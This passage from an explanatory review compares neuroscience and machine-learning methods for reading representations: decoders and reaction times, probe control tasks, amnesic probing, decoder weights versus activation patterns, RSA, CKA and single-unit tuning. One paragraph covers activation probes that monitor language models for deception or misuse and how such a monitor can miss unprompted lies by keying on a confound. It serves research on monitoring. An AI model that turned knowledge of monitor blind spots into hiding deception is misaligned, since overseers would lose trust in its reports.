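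| Distinction | Voxels with successful decoding | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (first set) | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate things, none for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate (second set) | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate things, none for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, none for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | none for either |
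| Food or not food | 1,092 | none for food, 154 for other things |

The gap between decoding and predicting behaviour was widest for faces and bodies. The decoder succeeded in almost as many locations as it did for animacy, but it predicted behaviour in only about 2% as many. For animacy, the share of predictive voxels rose from early visual areas towards higher temporal areas. In the second set, the decoder could also read animacy from prefrontal cortex, but there was no sign that its distances there predicted anyone's speed.

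Grootswagers and colleagues caution that a location without a correlation may still matter, because the brain may read the information there differently or use it for another task, and the people in the scanner were not categorising anything. They also caution that a correlation doesn't prove the brain uses the information. Large or colourful objects, for example, might be easy to recognise and also lie far from the classifier's boundary. Ritchie and colleagues favour testing for such correlations over relying on accuracy alone, because the test includes a model of how people decide, but they don't think it settles what a region represents. To find out whether the brain uses the information, researchers would have to change the activity.

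### When the probe learns the task itself

Held-out data is also a weaker test for probes of language models than for decoders of brain scans. A classifier that has only memorised its training examples will fail on new scans, but test sentences repeat words from the training sentences. A probe can memorise that "the" is a determiner and label it correctly each time it appears, even if the network has not processed grammar at all.

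Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve in this way. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags. If "cat" drew the tag for a verb, every "cat" in the corpus counted as a verb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, because the probe has to identify each word from its vector and learn its arbitrary tag.

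They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, include a linear probe and two versions of a probe with one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

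The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large one can also learn nearly 93% of a set of meaningless labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo has organised words by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made memorising harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and is often used to restrain probes, did not help, and even the linear probe memorised many of the meaningless labels.

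Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The higher accuracy therefore may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

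Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but criticised this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is quite unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a method that probes a language model by prompting it. The method reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

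Some alternatives don't require random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly one can describe the labels using the network's vectors, so a probe that needs a complicated rule scores worse than one that needs a simple rule. *Pareto Probing* (2020) balances accuracy against simplicity, because either is easy to game alone.

Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predict whether patching with a given state (copying it into another run) will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels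 among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate.

The score in this experiment is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 real probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected something besides position.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That is reasonable if "encodes" means that a simple probe can find the property in the representation. But a control task compares one probe's performance on two sets of labels without measuring the network's own behaviour, so a perfectly selective probe could still read information that the network never uses.

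### Properties that a network encodes but does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data designed to make a property of the input useless for the task. The networks received pairs of sentences and had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. From about 393,000 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both sentences had a past-tense main verb. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network choose the right answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

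They then probed both networks for tense, using sentences in which it did vary. In one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.93% after ordinary training and 82.79% after training on the past tense only, where chance was 50%. Results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The probe had a hidden layer, but it can't have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that indicated the property in the test sentences did not appear in its training sentences.

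Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random starting values and trained on the full set of pairs, accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. A probe can therefore detect information from an earlier stage of training, which a researcher may wrongly attribute to the task under study. Accuracy was still above chance, however, and in a further experiment with artificial data, the networks encoded a property that occurred purely as random noise. The sentence networks in this study are older and simpler than today's language models, but one clear case is enough to show that a network can encode a property that doesn't help with its task.

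Changing the training data takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't reveal what a finished network does with its information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested this by removing a property from a network's activations and observing whether the network's behaviour changed. If the network relies on the property, it should do worse without it.

In the simplest linear case, the researcher takes the direction that a probe uses and subtracts each pattern's component along it:

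$x' = x - \dfrac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w$

The four pictures from the earlier two-voxel example show the effect if we treat the voxels as units. The probe's weights are $w = (1, -1)$.

| Picture | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Horse | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| Cup | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Wardrobe | (3, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) |

The cat and the cup now have identical patterns, and so do the horse and the wardrobe. No decoder can tell animals from objects in these data, but the difference between small and large is intact. The researcher would pass the altered activations to the next layer and let the network finish its task. A sensible control is to remove a random direction instead and compare the results, since any damage might make the network worse.

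Hu and colleagues cite amnesic probing as evidence that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how important the information is for behaviour, and they compare this to a similar dissociation in a brain study by Grootswagers and colleagues. The network evidence is stronger because amnesic probing removes the information and tests the effect, whereas the brain study can only correlate decoded information with reaction times. But Ivanova and colleagues point out a limit of the experiment, which is that removing information about parts of speech from an early layer will harm a network even if it only processes that information several layers later.

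### Reading with weights and steering with patterns

Researchers are often interested in a decoder's weights as well as its accuracy, but a decoder can give a large weight to a voxel that carries none of the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, and warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut out the wrong tissue.

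Their simplest example has two channels, which could be voxels, electrodes or units. The first contains the signal of interest $s$ plus a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second contains only the distractor:

$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$

The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Its weights, $w = (1, -1)$, are equal in magnitude, even though the second channel carries no signal. The decoder uses that channel only to cancel the distractor.

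To find out where the signal really is, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels. Suppose that $s$ and $d$ are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. Then $x_1$ has variance $1 + 4 = 5$, $x_2$ has variance 4, and the covariance between them is also 4, because they share the distractor. The calculation is

$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$

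The general formula also divides by the variance of the decoder's output, which is 1 here. The result, $a = (1, 0)$, is what Haufe and colleagues call the signal's activation pattern, meaning how strongly each channel changes when the signal changes. It correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal. Elsewhere, "activation pattern" means the response to a single input.

In their second example, the weights are even more misleading. Two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Adding the second channel raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92, even though that channel contains no information about the class. A channel without signal would get a weight of zero if the channels were uncorrelated, but Haufe and colleagues note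 that this is hardly ever the case in real neuroimaging data.

Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, consider the correction theoretically sound but point out that the covariance matrix is hard to estimate from small samples of brain scans. For 500 voxels, the matrix has about 125,000 distinct entries, and the experiment by Haxby and colleagues provided only 96 blocks per person from which to estimate them.

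The distinction also matters for steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to a network's activations to strengthen a feature. Suppose the two channels are units and the researcher wants to raise $s$ by 1. Adding the pattern $(1, 0)$ does only that. Adding half the weights, $(0.5, -0.5)$, changes the decoder's output by the same amount, but it also lowers $d$ by 0.5, because the second unit contains only the distractor. Any later layer that uses $d$ will be affected, and the researcher may attribute the resulting behaviour to $s$.

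Judged by the probe's output alone, the weights would look like a better direction to step in than the pattern. The step $(0.5, -0.5)$ along the weights has a length of 0.71, while a step along the pattern needs a length of 1 to have the same effect on the output. Stepping along the weights is the shortest way to change the probe's output, but that isn't the same as changing the signal the way the network's inputs normally change it.

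Removing a signal requires the same care. If the researcher subtracts the component along the weights, as in the example with the four pictures, both units end up with the value $s/2 + d$. The old probe now reads zero, but a newly trained one could still recover part of the signal. Subtracting the pattern multiplied by the probe's output gives

$x - a\,(w \cdot x) = (s + d,\; d) - (s,\; 0) = (d,\; d)$

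which removes the signal completely and leaves the distractor untouched. In this example, the weights are the right tool for reading the signal, and the pattern is the right direction for adding or removing it. With two classes and a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the average activations of the two classes, so a researcher can find it without inspecting any weights.

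Steering along the pattern may still not change behaviour as intended. Haufe and colleagues stress that a pattern is only as good as the decoder it comes from. The pattern also describes how a signal appears in the activations, regardless of what later layers do with it.

### How the research goal determines the probe

There has been much argument over whether probes should be simple or powerful. Ivanova and colleagues answer that this depends on what the researcher wants to learn, and that the same is true of the choice between a decoder and an encoder. They distinguish five goals:

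| Goal | Direction | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a property is predictable from the activations | Decoder | No limit |
| Compare two sets of properties as descriptions of the activations | Preferably an encoder | No limit in principle, but the two sets must be comparable |
| Find targets for an intervention | Either | No limit in principle |
| Find out whether later stages could easily use the property | Decoder | Similar to what the later stage can compute |
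| Describe how the activations are organised | Either | The form of the probe is the hypothesis |

An encoder is better for the second goal because two sets of properties can be equally decodable even if one accounts for far more of the activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a layer mainly processes the sounds of words or their grammar. A decoder may find both, but if an encoder can predict most of the layer's activity from the sounds and little of it from the grammar, the layer is closer to a processor of sounds. The comparison has to be fair, however, because a list of every letter in a sentence will probably predict activations better than a list of grammatical labels simply because it contains more detail.

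Neuroscientists have usually justified linear decoders by the fourth goal. Ivanova and colleagues regard a weighted sum as a reasonable but inexact approximation, since many computations in a neuron's branches are nonlinear, as are most of the steps from one network layer to the next. For the fifth goal, simplicity is interesting in itself. When Alain and Bengio found that image classes become linearly separable in deeper layers, the linear form of the probe was part of the finding.

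This scheme resolves some of the dispute over the dictum. A decoder with unlimited power is a good instrument for the first goal but a poor one for the fourth. Even the right decoder for the fourth goal shows only that a later stage could use the information. Kriegeskorte, who had co-written the definition of explicit representation in 2013, later warned with Pamela Douglas that decoding models cannot in general be interpreted as models of how the brain processes information (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019).

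A probe that monitors a language model for deception or misuse serves the first goal. It reads the model's activations and raises an alarm when they resemble those from labelled examples of lies or harmful requests. Its designer can use a decoder of any complexity and judge it by how often it is wrong on new cases. The nearest equivalent in neuroscience is a brain–computer interface, which decodes brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. Haufe and colleagues note that accuracy matters more than interpretable weights in these interfaces, and Ritchie and colleagues add that the engineers draw no conclusions about how the brain works.

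A monitor can be useful in the same way even if nobody knows which cue it relies on, but then nobody can predict when the cue will be missing. If every lie in the training examples follows an instruction to lie, the probe may have learned to detect the instruction. Testing the probe on lies that nobody asked for might reveal this, but high accuracy on more examples of the same kind would not. The claim that a model represents its own statement as false, and that this contributes to the deception, belongs to the third and fourth goals. To support it, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the deception changes too.

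## Comparing representations without matching units

A decoder tests for a property that the researcher has already chosen, and its weights apply only to the brain or network it was fitted to. Sometimes researchers instead want to know whether two systems organise the same stimuli in the same way. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) point out in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that even two members of one species have different numbers of neurons, so researchers cannot compare them by matching every neuron in one with a counterpart in the other. They compare the fine detail of a representation to a fingerprint, which is unique to each person even though everyone's fingers do the same job.

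Even two networks with the same architecture don't match unit for unit if they started training from different random weights. Matching a brain to a network is harder, because a voxel pools many neurons and has no obvious counterpart among the network's units.

### Representational similarity analysis

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed comparing the relations between stimuli instead of the responses themselves. In this method, known as RSA, the researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems and records an activation pattern for each stimulus. The researcher measures how much every pair of patterns differs within each system. A common measure is $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two patterns, so it runs from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns to 2 for opposite ones.

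These values fill a table with one row and one column per stimulus, called a representational dissimilarity matrix. The researcher then correlates the entries of one system's matrix with those of the other. To test whether the correlation could be due to chance, the researcher shuffles the stimulus labels many times and recomputes it. The two matrices have the same rows and columns however many neurons or units each system has, so there is no need to match individual neurons to units. According to a guide by the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a matrix can also come from behaviour, such as people's judgements of how different two pictures look.

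An invented system with two units shows what this comparison ignores. Three stimuli produce the patterns (1, 0), (1, 1) and (4, 0). A second system has the same three points, rotated by 45 degrees around the origin:

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, rotated system | Unit 2, rotated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

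In the first system, unit 2 responds only to B. In the rotated system, unit 1 responds to A and C but not B, and unit 2 responds to all three stimuli. No unit behaves as before, and someone who studied them one at a time would conclude that the systems differ. But in both systems, the straight-line distance is 1 between A and B, 3 between A and C, and 3.16 between B and C.

A linear decoder would also work equally well on either system, given suitable weights. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), a linear decoder reveals a single projection of the points, while the full set of distances used in RSA captures the information available in any linear projection, if the noise is equal in all directions.

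The researcher's choice of measure determines which differences count. The example would not work with $1 - r$, because that measure subtracts each pattern's average over units, and a rotation changes the average. It also ignores the overall strength of a response, so in the first system it would treat A and C as identical, although C's response is four times as strong.

### The same pictures in monkeys and humans

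Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues applied RSA to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in monkeys and humans. The monkey data came from an earlier experiment that had recorded 674 neurons, one at a time, in two animals as they viewed 92 pictures. Four people looked at the same pictures in a scanner, and the researchers analysed the 316 IT voxels that had responded most strongly to pictures in separate runs. The 92 pictures form 4,186 pairs, so there were 4,186 dissimilarities for each species.

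The two sets of dissimilarities correlated at 0.49. In both species, animate and inanimate things formed separate clusters, and faces and bodies formed smaller clusters among the animate things. The researchers had not supplied these categories to the clustering procedure.

The division between animate and inanimate things did not explain all of the match. The correlation was 0.51 among animate things alone and 0.66 among pictures of humans, but only 0.20 among inanimate things. There was no reliable correlation within human faces (−0.05) or animal faces (0.12). The test was weak because each of these two groups had only 12 pictures, but it may also be that each species represents the faces of its own kind in a special way.

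The clusters might also arise because pictures of animals look alike. To test this, the researchers compared human IT with early visual cortex. In IT, pairs of one animate and one inanimate object were 36 percentile points more dissimilar than pairs from the same category. In early visual cortex, the difference was between 2 and 7 points, depending on how many voxels they included. Simple descriptions of the pictures, such as silhouettes, colour histograms and a simulation of V1, did not reproduce the clusters either.

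Yet the matrices for early visual cortex and IT correlated at 0.38, not far below the 0.49 between the species, even though early visual cortex almost entirely lacks the most conspicuous structure in IT. A single correlation doesn't show which part of the structure two systems share, so most of the study's evidence comes from the detailed comparisons.

There is some evidence that these distances are related to what people perceive. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013) found that people tend to judge two objects as similar if the objects evoke similar patterns in human IT. IT explained the judgements better than early visual cortex did. Like the correlations between decoding and reaction times, this doesn't establish that the brain uses the distances to judge similarity.

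### Centered kernel alignment

Researchers who compare artificial networks often use a score called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let $X$ be a table of activations with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and let $Y$ be the table for another layer or network with the same stimuli. After subtracting each unit's average over the stimuli, the linear version of the score is

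$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \dfrac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator compares every unit in one system with every unit in the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

This seems to have little to do with RSA, which never compares units across systems. The link is an identity that Kornblith and colleagues put at the centre of their method:

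$\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} (XX^{\mathsf T})_{ij}\,(YY^{\mathsf T})_{ij}$

The matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$ has one row and one column per stimulus, like a dissimilarity matrix. Its entry $k_{ij}$ is the dot product of the patterns for stimuli $i$ and $j$, found by multiplying the two patterns unit by unit and adding the products. These entries contain the same geometry as the distances, because

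$d_{ij}^2 = k_{ii} + k_{jj} - 2k_{ij}$

For A and B in the example, the centred dot products are $k_{AA} = 10/9$, $k_{BB} = 13/9$ and $k_{AB} = 7/9$, which give the correct squared distance of 1. One can also calculate all the centred dot products from the distances, so linear CKA and RSA with straight-line distances start from the same information and differ in how they compare the two matrices. RSA usually correlates the entries for pairs of different stimuli, which involves subtracting their average. CKA also includes each stimulus's dot product with itself and does not subtract that average. Both methods give a perfect match between the original and the rotated system.

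An older technique, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds weighted sums of units in the two systems that correlate as highly as possible. Its score does not change when either representation is stretched, as well as when it is rotated. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score with this property cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are stimuli. For example, with three stimuli and three independent dimensions, some linear transformation turns any arrangement of the points into any other.

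They then tested the scores on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten networks with the same design but different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer in one network, they used the scores to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth.

| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
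| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, a version of CCA that drops minor directions (best result) | 15.1% |
| CCA (best result) | 10.6% |

The gap was much smaller for Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, where all the scores did reasonably well.

CKA also revealed a fault similar to the one Alain and Bengio found with probes. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper by repeating layers, more than half of its layers had representations very similar to the last one. Linear classifiers confirmed that accuracy stopped improving before the network's halfway point.

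### A documented debt to neuroscience

There is much better evidence that neuroscience influenced CKA than that it influenced probing. Kornblith and colleagues write that the "extensive neuroscience literature" on RSA inspired them, and they cite RSA's use to compare brain regions, individuals and species. When they introduce the idea of comparing similarity matrices, they use the neuroscientists' name for such a matrix and credit Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini.

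Kornblith and colleagues took their research question partly from neuroscience, but the formula they applied to it, centered kernel alignment, had already been published by machine-learning researchers in 2002 and 2012. Its linear version is equivalent to a statistical coefficient from 1976.

RSA also has roots outside neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues trace their approach to mathematical psychology, particularly 1970 work by Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, and credit Shimon Edelman with first applying it to fMRI patterns in 1998. Kriegeskorte's and Kornblith's groups both cite a 2000 study by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell that compared representations in artificial networks, so the method did not simply pass from one field to the other.

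### How a score can mislead

Scores like CKA give more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, so a few extreme stimuli can dominate them. Suppose two networks have one unit each, so linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' responses. The first unit responds to four stimuli with 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the second with 1, −1, 1 and −1. These responses are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. If both units respond to a fifth stimulus with 10, CKA rises to 0.91, even though the responses to the first four are still uncorrelated.

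The CKA score can also fall when a network's function hasn't changed. In the two-unit system with stimuli A, B and C, making unit 2 ten times as active and dividing its outgoing weights by ten gives the next layer the same input as before, but CKA between the old and new versions is only 0.43. Davari and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that in many cases one can easily manipulate the CKA value by altering a network's representations, without substantially changing what the network does.

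Kornblith and colleagues had defended the score's sensitivity to this kind of stretching. Training does not treat all stretched versions of a representation alike, and the representations of networks trained from different random starts tend to vary most along the same directions. In their view, a score that ignored scale would miss this regularity. That is a good reason to use CKA on networks produced by ordinary training, but it doesn't justify inferring from the score alone that two networks work in the same way or in different ways.

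Too few stimuli can make unrelated systems look alike. In a space with many dimensions, random points all lie at about the same distance from one another, so two sets of pure noise have nearly the same geometry. For independent random activations with $p$ units in each network and $n$ stimuli, the uncorrected linear CKA is approximately

$\dfrac{p}{p+n}$

With 1,000 units and 100 stimuli, this is about 0.91, and with 10,000 stimuli it is about 0.09. The correlation used in RSA avoids this problem because it subtracts the average dissimilarity. Kornblith and colleagues mention an unbiased estimator for the quantity CKA is based on, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the correction for both kinds of network.

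Brain scans also introduce a distortion that exact recordings from a network do not have. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, showed that the usual way of estimating patterns from noisy fMRI data creates spurious structure in the similarity matrix, and proposed a Bayesian method to reduce it. This distortion is unlikely to explain the match between monkeys and humans, because the monkey data came from electrodes and the people saw the pictures in random order.

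More stimuli and better estimates won't help if the stimuli are confounded. Suppose every animal pictured is brown and every object is grey. A system that detects only colour and a system that detects only life will produce identical matrices, and RSA will show a perfect match even though the systems have different functions. Adding grey animals and brown objects would distinguish them. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, by Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, examines problems with inferences from RSA. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues addressed the worry about confounding by testing simple visual models, but they could rule out only the alternatives they tested.

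### Whether networks converge

Changing the measure has reversed one conclusion about whether networks learn similar representations. Studies from 2017 and 2018 had suggested that the middle layers of networks trained from different random starts have little in common. One study searched two networks for groups of units that could reproduce each other's activity and found only very small groups. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found clear correspondences between such networks, and even between networks of different designs.

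The similarity was partial. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 developed early layers similar to those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but their later layers were not similar. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the design of the networks can't explain the similarity. In the layer before the output, which had 64 units, two networks trained on CIFAR-10 shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

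Kornblith and colleagues also found that wider networks resemble each other more, but this result is harder to interpret because adding units without adding stimuli raises the uncorrected similarity score even when the representations are noise. Any claim that networks become more alike as they grow has the same problem unless the researcher corrects for size.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks trained in different ways are converging on a shared representation. They also introduced a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of stimuli that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks. *RL's Razor* (2025) includes the formula. Two networks can have nearly the same neighbours for each stimulus but arrange the larger groups differently, so networks that converge by this measure may not converge by ordinary CKA.

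Local and global measures behave differently in practice. In the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, a version of CKA that emphasised small distances found the correct layer 80.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the linear version. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tests whether models that are similar on one set of images are also similar on others, and finds that this depends on their training objective. The evidence for convergence is therefore strongest for the early layers of image networks with similar training. A universal representation would have to appear with several measures and on many kinds of stimuli, after correction for network size.

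## Finding what a single unit responds to

RSA and CKA can give two systems a perfect similarity score even when no unit in one behaves like any unit in the other. An older kind of experiment measures the tuning of one neuron or unit at a time, meaning how strongly it responds to different stimuli. Nobody can try every stimulus, so the result depends on how the experimenter chooses which ones to try.

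### Slits of light and photographs of actors

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded several hundred neurons in the primary visual cortex of 24 lightly anaesthetised cats. They based their findings on 45 neurons that they studied for two to nine hours each. They shone a small spot of light on one part of the retina after another and noted where it raised or lowered the neuron's firing. Most neurons had regions of both kinds side by side, often a long narrow strip of one kind flanked by regions of the other.

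One neuron responded weakly to a spot of light in the centre of its receptive field and not at all to a large spot that covered the whole field. A narrow vertical slit made it fire strongly, but a horizontal slit through the same centre had no effect. Hubel and Wiesel explained this by proposing that the effects of light add within a region and cancel between opposing regions. In an example with invented weights, the field is a three-by-three grid in which each patch in the middle column has a weight of 2 and each patch in the outer columns has a weight of −1. The lit patches then sum to 2 for the small spot, 0 for the large spot, 6 for the vertical slit and 0 for the horizontal slit.

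| Stimulus | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Spot in the centre | 2 | 2 |
| Vertical slit, middle column | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |
| Horizontal slit, middle row | −1 + 2 − 1 | 0 |
| Light on the whole grid | 6 − 6 | 0 |

This is the same kind of weighted sum that an artificial unit computes.

When a neuron did not respond well enough to small spots to be mapped, Hubel and Wiesel changed the size, shape and orientation of the stimulus until they got a clear response. A few neurons responded only to moving light. The choice of stimulus mattered, since other researchers who had used only diffuse light had failed to activate about half of the units they recorded in this area. Hubel and Wiesel warned that 45 neurons were few and that their electrodes might miss small or silent cells, and they did not sort the receptive fields into separate classes.

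Finding a neuron that responds to a particular person requires more complex stimuli than slits of light. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In a morning session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers quickly identified the pictures that evoked a response. Later they showed three to eight different views of each person, building, animal or object in those pictures, presenting each view six times for one second each time.

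The researchers used the first session to guess what each neuron responded to and the second to test that guess, much as a decoder is tested on data kept out of its training. Of the 993 units recorded, 343 were single neurons and 650 were small groups of neurons whose signals the electrodes could not separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture in the test sessions, and on average these responded to just 2.8% of the pictures.

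The most famous of them was a neuron in one patient's left hippocampus. The patient saw 87 pictures, and the neuron responded to all seven that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It averaged almost five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after such a picture appeared and was nearly silent otherwise. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs and a drawing of the actress Halle Berry, to Berry dressed as Catwoman and to her written name, but not to other women dressed as Catwoman.

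Of the 132 recordings, 51 showed this kind of invariance, responding to different views of the same person or object. To count, a recording had to separate those views from the other pictures better than it separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Eight of the 132 responded to a person or object and also to the written name. One group of neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The same group also responded to the words "Sydney Opera". A resemblance between the buildings might explain the response to both of them, but not the response to the words.

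Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that the code is sparse and explicit, so a very small number of neurons could in principle reveal who is in the picture. They did not claim that any neuron stands for only one person. Some units responded to two individuals, and half an hour of pictures covers a tiny part of what a neuron might respond to. They also thought it suspicious that they had found effective pictures so quickly.

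A rough calculation supports this last reason. Suppose a patient recognises 10,000 people and things, and each neuron responds to exactly one of them, all equally often. A set of 94 pictures would then include the right one for a given neuron less than 1% of the time, so about nine of the 993 recordings would show a response. The researchers found 132. More neurons may respond to familiar celebrities than to other people and things, and many recordings pooled several cells, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of these neurons also respond to things nobody showed the patient.

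Even the best-known neuron, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", has been relabeled. An article in Nautilus describes it as responding to Rachel, Aniston's character in *Friends*, and not to the actress herself. Its responses to seven photographs of Aniston fit either description.

### Drawing a stimulus by optimisation

In an artificial network, a researcher can test a unit on a whole dataset instead of the 87 pictures. The simplest method is to run every image through the network and look at those that activate the unit most, which researchers call its top dataset examples. However, these examples may share more than one property. If they all show dogs on grass, the unit may respond to the dogs, the grass or both.

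Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, recommend creating an image from scratch instead, because this helps to separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. The method begins with random noise. The computer runs this image through the network and calculates, for every pixel, how much the unit's activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the procedure many times:

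$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla a(x_t)$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the unit's activation, $\nabla a$ is the list of derivatives of $a$ with respect to each pixel, and $\eta$ sets the step size. For the grid of nine patches, the derivatives are just the weights. With $\eta = 0.1$, one step brightens the middle column by 0.2 and darkens the outer columns by 0.1, which raises the sum by 1.8. Repeated steps produce a bright vertical bar between dark flanks, much like Hubel and Wiesel's best slit. In a deep network the derivatives change as the image changes, so the computer must recalculate them at every step.

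Hubel and Wiesel also searched for stimuli that produced a stronger response, by trial and error. But they could measure only a neuron's response to the stimulus on the screen, whereas a researcher studying a network can also compute the derivative of a unit's response with respect to every pixel at once. For an image of 10,000 pixels, measuring the same derivatives in a brain would take thousands of presentations, each producing a noisy response.

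The bare method works badly. It tends to produce noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real pictures. These resemble adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Researchers therefore restrict the search in one of three main ways:

- They penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, which also suppresses genuine edges.
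- They shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain.
- They use a second model that has learned what natural images look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the second model.

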